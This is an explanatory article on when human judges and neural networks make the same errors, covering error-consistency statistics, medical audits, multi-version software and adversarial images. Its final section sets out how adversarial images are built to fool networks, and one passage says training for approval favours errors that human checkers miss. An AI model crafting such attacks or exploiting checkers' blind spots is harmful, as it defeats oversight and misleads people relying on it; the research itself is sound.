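# Shared failures of human judges and neural networks

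## What it means for a person and a network to fail alike

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples well. Networks now do many tasks that people also do, such as reading scans, matching faces and grading answers. Organisations often pair the two, with either one checking the other's judgments. This makes sense if people and networks make mistakes on different cases, and how often they do varies with the task.

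Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had withdrawn thousands of dollars with a fake military ID. Facial recognition software at the neighbouring West Fargo police department returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driver's licence and social media photographs, and she became a suspect. She spent more than five months in custody. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her lawsuit, which cites bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

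The detective's comparison was the safeguard. When a checker accepts a wrong verdict, the error stands and carries more authority than before, because two judges seem to agree.

The case is an imperfect example, though. Police chief Dave Zibolski explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that West Fargo had run the photograph on the fake ID through its software, and that the Fargo detectives wrongly assumed it had run the surveillance images too. So the software may have found a reasonable match for the face on the ID, while the detective was judging the woman in the video. Showing that two judges failed together requires giving both the same item and scoring them against the same answer key, the set of verdicts counted as correct.

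Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is a useful check on a doctor. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives the example of two models that are both 90% accurate. One makes its mistakes on the same cases that clinicians get wrong, while the other gets those cases right. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 10 patients in 100. A model that gives the same wrong diagnoses for the same 10 patients catches none of the doctor's mistakes. A model that misdiagnoses 10 other patients disagrees with the doctor about 20 people, and a careful review of those 20 cases could correct all 10 of the doctor's errors.

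### How each kind of model comes to a verdict

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the last layer as representing a probability for each label given the picture. The classifier normally outputs the label with the highest probability. Training uses labelled pictures and adjusts the weights to make each picture's given label more probable.

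A large language model (LLM) similarly takes the words so far and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights come first from training it to predict a very large body of mostly human writing, and usually then from further training on human or model feedback. Its verdict on a question is whatever answer the resulting text contains.

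An LLM judge is an LLM used to grade answers. Its prompt contains the question, one or more answers and sometimes a marking scheme, and the model writes a score or names the better answer. These scores and choices can be biased in one direction. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) audited the decisions that clinical AI systems make on the way to a diagnosis. An automated judge rated 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' reference standard.

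A reward model outputs a single number for an answer. Its training data are pairs of answers in which a person marked the one they preferred. In the usual form, if the model gives answers A and B the numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Developers then use the number as a target when they train an LLM, which makes high-scoring answers more common.

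All of these models learn from labels, sentences or choices that people produced, which is itself a reason not to assume that their failures are independent of human failures.

### Both wrong, the same wrong answer, the same reason

"The person and the model fail alike" can mean that both are wrong on the same item, that both give the same wrong answer, or that both go wrong for the same reason. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so, though each requires different evidence.

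Suppose someone writes a 7 with a bar through the stem, as many Europeans do. A clerk at the end of a long shift types 1, and a classifier whose training digits had no bars labels it 2. This is a joint error, an item on which both judges are wrong. Their wrong answers differ, and so do the reasons, since the clerk was tired and the classifier's training data had a gap. If the classifier had also output 1, the answers would have matched, but the reasons would still have differed. Two judges can also give different wrong answers for the same reason. For example, a blot over the top of the digit might lead the clerk to type 1 and the classifier to output 4.

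When a person and an LLM judge choose between only two answers and both are wrong, they must have picked the same wrong answer, so the match adds no information. With more options, a match means more, but researchers often ignore it. For example, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people and networks on pictures with 16 possible categories and recorded only whether each response was right or wrong.

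Even if a person and a network always gave the same outputs, they might use different strategies. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which always sort a list into the same order but by different steps. On their account, similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

Real records are less clear than the barred 7. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 breast cancers found between screening rounds in Bergen, Norway. In one case, two radiologists passed a 57-year-old woman's scan in 2018, and doctors found an 18 mm invasive tumour in 2019. Three radiologists who knew the diagnosis then reviewed the case. They saw a mass at the site on the 2018 scan and classed the case as a false negative, meaning that the signs had been obvious. The researchers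 also ran AI software on that scan. It gave a score of 8 out of 10, an intermediate risk, and marked a spot that did not match the tumour.

If the item is "where is the cancer?", both judges were wrong but gave different answers, since the radiologists flagged nothing and the software flagged the wrong place. If the item is "should this woman come back for more tests?", the software's score of 8 might count as correct, depending on where the clinic sets its threshold. Neither the scan nor the software's mark shows why either judge went wrong. The woman's case was also not typical, since the software marked the right place in five of the eight cancers that the review classed as false negatives. Those eight cases cannot give a rate of joint errors for screening in general, because the sample contains only cancers that the original screening missed.

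### Why people expected different failures

Adversarial images are a major reason people believe that networks make an alien kind of mistake. These are images that someone has altered on purpose so that a network misclassifies them. Szegedy and colleagues made the first well-known ones in 2013. They took a picture that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the picture that would make the network output that label. For every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network labelled every altered version an ostrich.

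People and networks can struggle with different images, as a comparison in the same work shows. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. They also made far smaller, deliberately chosen changes that left the digits easy for people to read, and the networks they were designed to fool scored 0%.

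In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's classification of a panda photograph by adding a pattern too faint for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The picture became the standard illustration. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces it and reports that the network's label changed from panda to gibbon.

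Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a weighted sum has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input numbers, so with the panda's $\epsilon$ of 0.007 the sum would grow by roughly 1,050 times the average weight size. Deep networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because the classifiers work well on natural pictures but fail on improbable ones.

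Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another, even one with a different design or trained on entirely different examples. Networks apparently shared weaknesses that people didn't have, which made a person seem a better check on a network than a second network. Elsayed and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the prevailing view was that transferable adversarial images don't affect human perception, and that nobody had tested this thoroughly.

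Adversarial images were always weaker evidence than they seemed about how often people and networks make the same everyday errors. The search for them looks for the smallest change that alters the network's output, so it favours pictures that a person still gets right. Szegedy and colleagues described the images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely find. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial image is defined only as one designed to cause a mistake, so a person could in principle make the same mistake. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) summarises later experiments, which found that such changes do sway people slightly.

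### Four routes to a shared failure

Some items are hard for anyone, which is enough to produce extra joint errors between judges who have nothing else in common. Suppose half the items on a test are easy, with a 1% chance of error for each judge, and half are hard, with a 19% chance. Each judge errs on 10% of items overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would err on 1% of items. But if their errors are independent only within each half, both err on 1.81% of items, the average of $0.01^2$ and $0.19^2$. Amoei and colleagues cite a similar result from engineering. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of a program through a million tests each and found that the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

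Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two models on breast cancers that two radiologists had overlooked at an earlier screening although the signs were visible. The better model still detected 83.0% of them, compared with 89.5% of the other cancers, so the cancers the radiologists missed were somewhat harder for the model too.

An LLM may also reproduce false beliefs and bad rules of thumb that are common in the human writing it learns from, even on easy items. Amoei and colleagues raise this possibility for medical text, which may contain the same shortcuts that mislead clinicians. They also warn against assuming that biases with the same name work the same way. Clinicians "anchor" when they fixate on a first impression. Researchers have reported anchoring in an LLM too, but there it plausibly comes from the content and order of the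 prompt. A clinician and an LLM can both be prone to anchoring and still make errors on different patients.

Training for human approval can pass on old mistakes and, worse, favour errors that people don't notice. Suppose people comparing answers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A reward model that predicts their choices well will score the confident answer higher, and an LLM trained towards high scores will produce more like it. People mark down the errors they notice, so the errors that survive training are the ones a human checker will later miss.

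Finally, either judge may copy the other. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which, across 58 sampled cases, a model gave all of the clinician's listed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. In another trial they cite, by Qazi and colleagues (2026), physicians who received wrong recommendations from an LLM were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate. Two judges with quite different weaknesses can therefore lose the benefit of that difference as soon as one sees the other's verdict.

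An experimenter first has to rule out copying by having each judge give a verdict alone. The next step is to count the joint errors and compare them with the number expected by chance from the two accuracies. An excess shows that the errors overlap, but it is little evidence of why, since hard items produce an excess by themselves. To find a common cause, meaning something that produces errors in both judges, the experimenter has to vary the suspected cause while keeping the right answer fixed, and see whether both sets of verdicts change. For pictures, the suspected cause may be a pattern of pixels. For text, it may be the social group that a question mentions, the length or tone of an answer, or wording that invites a popular falsehood. Decisions about how to combine people and models come after these tests, because the remedy depends on the cause. Keeping two judges apart prevents copying,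 for example, but does nothing about a falsehood that both had already learned.

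## Scoring the errors that people and models make together

### The four cells

To count joint errors, an experimenter needs a paired record, with one row per item containing the person's verdict and the model's. The person works unaided and gives a verdict before seeing the model's. The model gets the same information and must not be updated partway through, since that would mix two models in one record. The experimenter then marks both verdicts against an answer key fixed in advance and sorts each item into one of four cells: both right, only the person wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

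Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to run this audit on their own cases before adopting a diagnostic LLM. As far as they know, nobody has published one, so they illustrate it with invented figures for 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0% of them, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
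| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both judges would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. The table has 15, which is 2.1 times as many.

The model's answer could correct the clinician in the 80 cases where only the clinician was wrong, but could lead the clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis in the 60 where only the model was wrong. The table can't show how often either would happen, because the clinician and the model each made a diagnosis without the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

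Mistakes in the answer key matter a lot because joint errors are rare. If the key is wrong and both judges give the true answer, the case is recorded as a joint error. Five such mistakes in 1,000 cases would account for a third of the 15 joint errors. A key written by other clinicians can cause the opposite problem, since it may contain the same mistakes that the clinician under test makes. If the model also makes the mistake, the case counts as "both right", and if the model answers correctly, the case counts as a model-only error. A later biopsy makes a better key than a colleague's opinion. Correcting only the apparent joint errors can only lower their number, so any recheck of the key should also include a random sample of items from the other three cells.

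### Why the same overlap can look large or small

The usual measure of overlap between people and networks is error consistency, written κ (kappa). It adapts a 1960 statistic for agreement between human raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here $p_{obs}$ is the share of items on which the judges are both right or both wrong, and $p_{exp}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For judges with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, $p_{exp} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. κ is 1 when the judges are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 when they overlap only as much as chance predicts. A negative κ means that each judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. In the hospital example, $p_{obs}$ is 0.860 and $p_{exp}$ is 0.844, so κ is about 0.10.

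Error correlation, written φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation between the two records when an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. If the judges' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and they are both wrong on a share $p_{12}$ of items, then

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

This also comes to about 0.10 for the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their comparison of people and networks, citing earlier work that found it a poor measure of agreement. For right-or-wrong records, the choice between φ and κ matters less than that exclusion suggests, because the two always have the same sign and are equal when the judges are equally accurate.

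The same result can be reported as "2.1 times as many joint errors as expected", which sounds alarming, or as "a κ of 0.10", which sounds negligible. The ratio is large because only about 7 joint errors were expected, so 8 more were enough to double the total. κ instead compares the excess with how much more the judges could have overlapped. The model made 75 errors, so there could have been up to 75 joint errors, or 68 more than expected.

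For a given κ, the ratio of actual to expected joint errors depends on how often the judges err. When both err on a share $p$ of items, the ratio is $1 + \kappa(1-p)/p$. A κ of 0.10 then means 10.9 times the expected number of joint errors if each judge errs on 1% of items, but only 1.15 times if each errs on 40%. Ratios from easy and hard tasks therefore can't be compared.

For the hospital, a more useful measure may be the share of the clinician's errors that the model could catch. The model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, or 84%. If their errors were independent, it would be right in about 88. The overlap therefore means that the model misses about 8 more of the clinician's errors per 1,000 patients, though it could still catch most of them.

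Rearranging the formula for φ splits the joint errors into a part due to the error rates and a part due to the correlation:

$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this split to pairs of LLMs judging whether claims were true. They used simple trained classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, φ averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because the models' individual error rates alone accounted for about half of these joint errors. A second judge whose errors are less correlated with the first's can even produce more joint errors if it is less accurate.

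Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital should reject a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected. In their example, that limit is 0.86% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for the joint error rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, so the model fails. However, a model whose errors were independent of the clinician's would also often not pass. It would produce about 7 joint errors per 1,000 cases, but the upper end of the interval falls below the limit in a 1,000-case audit only if there are 2 or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a model would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

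Few hospitals could check 20,000 diagnoses against a reliable answer key. Amoei and colleagues accept that a site with too few cases would have to restrict the model's use. They also want a tighter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm, but if these make up about 1% of cases, a 1,000-case audit would include only about 10. A limit on the joint error rate would be easier to test than a limit on the ratio, and arguably closer to what matters to patients.

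### How much overlap is a lot?

Geirhos and colleagues first used κ to compare people with image networks in 2020. They used data from experiments in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Some pictures were ordinary photographs, while others were line drawings, silhouettes, or images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The main comparison covered 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

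Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, had a κ of 0.068 with people, and AlexNet, from 2012, had 0.080. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The highest κ between two networks was 0.793. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies. Silhouettes were a partial exception, since the errors of more accurate networks overlapped more with people's. These networks are now many generations old, so their results are a starting point for comparison but can't be assumed to hold for current models.

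The κ between pairs of people is the benchmark for interpreting the low scores. Two people looking at the same pictures still guess, lose concentration and notice different details, so it would be unreasonable to expect a network to reach a κ of 1. A network with a κ of 0.33 would match a person's pattern of errors about as closely as another person does. Pairs of people also err together on hard pictures, so the comparison partly accounts for difficulty.

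In the hospital, too, a κ of 0.10 between clinician and model is hard to interpret until a second clinician has judged the same cases unaided. If the two clinicians have a κ of 0.30, the model's errors are more independent of the first clinician's than a colleague's would be. If they have a κ of 0.05, an equally accurate colleague would be the better check.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to read κ. Suppose the second judge copies the first judge's result, right or wrong, on some share of items and errs at random at its usual rate on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. On this reading, two people in the 2020 data behaved as though one had copied the other on a third of the pictures. The share was about one picture in fifteen for ResNet-50 and a person, and it is about one case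 in ten for the hospital. None of these judges actually copied, and κ does not explain why their errors overlap.

When two judges differ in accuracy, κ has a ceiling below 1. If one judge errs on 5% of items and the other errs on 20%, including every item the first gets wrong, κ is only 0.35, even though the second judge can't catch any of the first one's errors. Klein and colleagues also prove that if one judge makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other judge does.

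This is a problem when κ between people is the benchmark for networks, because two people usually have similar accuracies while a person and a network often don't. In the silhouette experiment, people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%. A pair with those accuracies can't have a κ above 0.56, so the difference in accuracy may explain part of the gap between human pairs and human–network pairs. To compare networks of different accuracy, Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time. κ then equals the share copied from the person, however accurate the network is.

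κ is also very noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated its uncertainty by drawing items at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ each time. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, roughly the size of the gap between human pairs and human–network pairs in a well-known 2021 benchmark. They advise at least 1,000 items per judge and an accuracy near 75%, and never above 90%.

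A hospital can't follow the advice about accuracy because it can't choose how hard its cases are. With the invented figures, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for κ of about 0.02 to 0.18, even with 1,000 cases. The errors overlap more than chance predicts, but how much more is quite uncertain.

Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and others, and its main conclusion held up. People still overlapped more with each other than with any of the 52 networks tested. The finer ranking of the networks didn't hold up, because no network's interval was separate from its neighbours'. Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain. One network was clearly the most consistent with people, but any of the top ten could have been second. A claim that one model makes slightly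 more human-like errors than another therefore needs far more data than these comparisons had.

### Hard items alone can make judges fail together

Software engineers had this argument decades earlier about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment with 27 programs, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

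Students at two American universities wrote the programs for a simple anti-missile system, which used radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters ran it on the main set of one million. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

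Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on Knight and Leveson's statistics, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

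Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already given a mathematical account of how coincident failures arise. That account also applies to people and models.

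Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen judge gets item $x$ wrong. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, though "difficulty" is a simpler name. If two judges work separately, the probability that both get item $x$ wrong is $\theta(x)^2$. The joint error rate for the whole test is the average of these squares. Since the average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance,

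$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate that independent errors would give. If items vary in difficulty, the variance is positive and joint errors exceed that rate.

Suppose each judge has a 0.6 probability of error on 10% of the items and a 0.05 probability on the rest. The average error rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10.5%, so if errors were independent across all items, two judges would both be wrong on 1.1% of them. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.0025 = 3.8%. This gives a κ of 0.29, not far below the figure for pairs of people in the 2020 experiments, although the judges' errors in this example are related only because the same items are hard for both.

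Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both judges come from the same population, so that an item is equally hard for either. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs written by different methods. For people and models, item $x$ can have a difficulty $\theta_P(x)$ for people and another, $\theta_M(x)$, for models. The joint error rate of a mixed pair is then

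$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta_P]\,E[\theta_M] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_P, \theta_M)$$

The covariance is positive if items that are hard for people also tend to be hard for models, and negative if they tend to be easier for models. Suppose people and models each find 10% of items hard, with the same error rates as before, but no item is hard for both. The joint error rate falls to 0.8%, below the 1.1% that independence predicts. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes negative covariance between software versions as even better than independence, because each version is especially reliable where the other is weak.

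The formula also limits how often a person and a model can both be wrong. If the judges work separately, that rate can't be higher than the geometric mean of the rates for two people and for two models. For example, if two people are both wrong on 4% of items and two models on 1%, a person and a model are both wrong on at most 2%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* similarly describes the Eckhardt and Lee result as the worst case. The limit doesn't guarantee that mixing is the best choice, since two models might still do better than a person and a model.

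The sign of the covariance may differ from task to task. The mammography study by Jiang and colleagues suggests that it is positive there, since their model detected a smaller share of the cancers that radiologists had missed than of those they had detected.

### From overlap to cause

Someone deciding whether to rely on a pair of judges may not need to know why they err together. Knight and Leveson made the same point about running software. But fixing the problem, or predicting whether it will recur on other items, requires knowing the cause.

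Programs have an advantage here because researchers can read them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial 200 tests. In the main million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, when 115 such cases were expected.

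The failures were concentrated in two of the fifteen launch conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Programs in different languages and from different companies' models made this mistake. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

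Some of the other failures came from an ambiguity in how the instructions defined an angle. Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the shared faults they found in 1986 came from ambiguous instructions. The equivalent for a human judge and a model would be a badly worded question that both interpret in a reasonable way that the answer key doesn't allow.

The 2026 results also show how sensitive the ratio is to the expected number of joint failures. The Python programs had 419 joint failures, and so did the Pascal programs. That was 17 times the expected number for Python and 155 times for Pascal, because there were fewer Pascal programs and their individual failure rates implied fewer coincidences. Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. A majority vote can remove a failure only if just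 one of the three programs has it.

Nobody can read a person's reasoning in this way, and a network's weights are not much easier to read. A sensible first check is to compare items of equal difficulty. The experimenter sorts the items into difficulty bands using evidence other than the two verdicts, such as the error rate of a separate group of people. In the earlier example, two judges are both wrong on 36% of the hard items and 0.25% of the easy ones, exactly what independence predicts within each band. If they were both wrong more often than independence predicts within a band, that would suggest that something besides difficulty contributed to their shared errors.

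It wouldn't be proof, though, because items within a band still vary, and items that are equally difficult for people may not be equally difficult for a model. The check can also hide a real common cause. Some questions may be hard because a misleading cue sends most people to the same wrong answer. Sorting by difficulty then puts those questions in one band, and the excess disappears even though the cue caused it.

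Next, the experimenter can check whether the judges give the same wrong answer, which κ does not measure. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared two kinds of image network with people on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. By κ, the newer Vision Transformer was closer to people than a ResNet was. They then compared which of the 240 possible confusions among 16 categories each judge made, such as calling a car a truck. By this measure, the ResNet was closer to people. Across models, the measure did not correlate with κ.

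Tuli and colleagues compared overall patterns of confusion, which is weaker evidence than matching answers on individual items. Some matches are expected even on individual items. If wrong answers were spread evenly over 15 wrong categories, two judges who were both wrong would match one time in 15. But judges usually choose a few wrong answers more often than the rest, so the rate at which two people give the same wrong answer is a better baseline.

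A shared mistake may also produce few joint errors. In the 1986 experiment, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times.

The most direct test is to change the suspected cause. Suppose a hospital thinks referral letters mislead both its clinicians and its model by suggesting a wrong diagnosis. It can prepare two versions of each case, identical except that one letter names a plausible wrong diagnosis and the other names none. Each clinician sees only one version of a given case, chosen at random, because remembering one version would affect their verdict on the other. A third version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show whether any added text has the same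 effect.

If the suggestion raises the clinicians' error rate from 10% to 25% and the model's from 8% to 20%, it is a common cause of errors. If only the clinicians' rate rises, it is not a common cause, however many joint errors the original audit found. Knight and Leveson could run a similar test by removing faults, because they had corrected each fault they found in the programs and could switch the corrections on and off.

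The four-cell audit could easily miss a common cause this strong. Suppose half of the hospital's letters contain a misleading suggestion, and within each half the two judges err independently. They are both wrong in 5% of the cases with the suggestion and 0.8% of those without it, or 2.9% overall. Their average error rates are 17.5% and 14%, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong in 2.45% of cases. The suggestion has more than doubled each judge's error rate, yet κ is only 0.03, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in an audit of 1,000 cases. κ is therefore weak evidence about whether there is a common cause when it is low, as well as when it is high.

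The change should also come in several wordings or forms, because failures can depend on accidental details. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran the 1986 programs on slightly different inputs after a failure. The chance that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

### When nobody has the answers

Scoring shared errors requires an answer key, and people often want a second judge because they don't have one. Without a key, they can still tell that at least one judge is wrong when the two disagree, but they can't distinguish a shared error from a shared correct answer.

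Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some joint errors exist without knowing the right answers. Their method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each judge considers each claim separately. A judge who accepts both claims has accepted a false one, so two judges who both do this have made a joint error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the "consistency floor", a minimum for the rate at which both judges accept the false claim.

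The method can't detect a joint error if either judge is consistent. Suppose two judges assess 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor on their joint error rate is 6%. In the other 4, at least one judge rejects the true claim. Without an answer key, the method can't distinguish those 4 pairs from pairs where the judges agree on the truth.

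Gorbett and colleagues calculated the floor for pairs of models drawn from 15 LLMs, using four sets of claims. It initially accounted for 71% to 98% of the joint errors in the models' yes-or-no answers, largely because the models answered yes too often. Correcting for this bias lowered the range to 30% to 78%. On three of the four sets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%.

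The floor is less useful with a better judge, because training a judge to be consistent removes contradictions without necessarily removing mistakes. A person who notices that two claims are opposites may also accept only one for the sake of consistency, so human judges should see the two claims far apart. The claims in each pair must also be unable to both be true. Otherwise, a judgment that correctly accepts both would count as a proven joint error.

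Without an answer key, there is no useful upper limit on joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the lowest limit that the verdicts alone can guarantee is the share of pairs on which both judges accept the same claim, since every such agreement might be false. For the models' answers, that limit was typically 71% to 94% of pairs, while the actual rate of joint errors was between 2% and 33%. Other methods estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, but they usually assume that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Gorbett and colleagues used one of these methods to set upper limits, but on film reviews its limit was below the actual rate of joint errors for most pairs of models.

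A reliable lower limit requires finding the truth for at least some items. It makes more sense to sample items on which the judges agree, since disagreements are already easy to notice. If 300 randomly chosen agreements are all correct, then with 95% confidence no more than about 1% of the agreements are wrong. If nobody can establish the truth even for a sample, agreement between a person and a model is still evidence, but we don't know how strong it is.

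## Testing whether images that fool a network also sway people

Adversarial images let an experimenter change the suspected cause of an error without changing the rest of the picture. The experimenter can show the same photograph of a cat with or without a pattern that makes networks call it a dog. If the pattern also makes people answer "dog" more often, it causes errors in both networks and people, even if its effect on people is much weaker. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018.

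Error consistency can't measure the effect, because the experimenters keep only pictures that the networks get wrong, which makes κ 0 whatever people answer.

### Building the images

To make an adversarial image, a program normally uses the network's weights to work out how each pixel affects the output. Nobody can do that with a person's brain. But earlier work on transfer had found that an image made to fool five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues therefore attacked ten networks at once to make images that might also fool people.

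All ten were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, and had been trained on ImageNet. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", are too specific for most people, so the researchers merged some of them into six familiar classes in three groups: pets (cats and dogs), hazards (spiders and snakes) and vegetables (broccoli and cabbage). A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for the individual breeds.

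People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, while a network receives every part of a picture equally sharply. A fine pattern in one corner could therefore fool a network even though the viewer's eye can't resolve it. To keep the search for fooling images from relying on such patterns, the researchers put a layer in front of each network that kept the centre of the picture sharp and blurred the rest increasingly towards the edges. They calculated the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance to the screen.

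Let $X$ be the original picture and $y$ the wrong class in the pair. $P_{ens}(y \mid X')$ is the ten networks' combined probability that an altered picture $X'$ shows that class, based on the geometric mean of their separate probabilities. The adversarial image is then

$$X_{adv} = \arg\min_{X'} \; \big[-\log P_{ens}(y \mid X')\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X' - X \rVert_\infty = \epsilon$$

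The researchers searched for the picture with the highest combined probability of the wrong class, given that the largest change to any pixel value was exactly $\epsilon$. In the main test $\epsilon$ was 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about an eighth of the range. Viewers could notice a change of this size, but the researchers judged it too small to make a cat look like a dog to someone with unlimited time.

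The program finds an approximate solution in small steps. If $J$ is the quantity in square brackets, each step computes

$$X_n = \mathrm{clip}\big(X_{n-1} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(X_{n-1})),\; X - \epsilon,\; X + \epsilon\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower $J$. The step moves every value by $\alpha = 2$ levels in the direction that lowers $J$, and "clip" pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original.

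For the main test, the researchers kept an altered picture only if it fooled all ten networks. They also tried their pictures on two networks they hadn't used in the search, and the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

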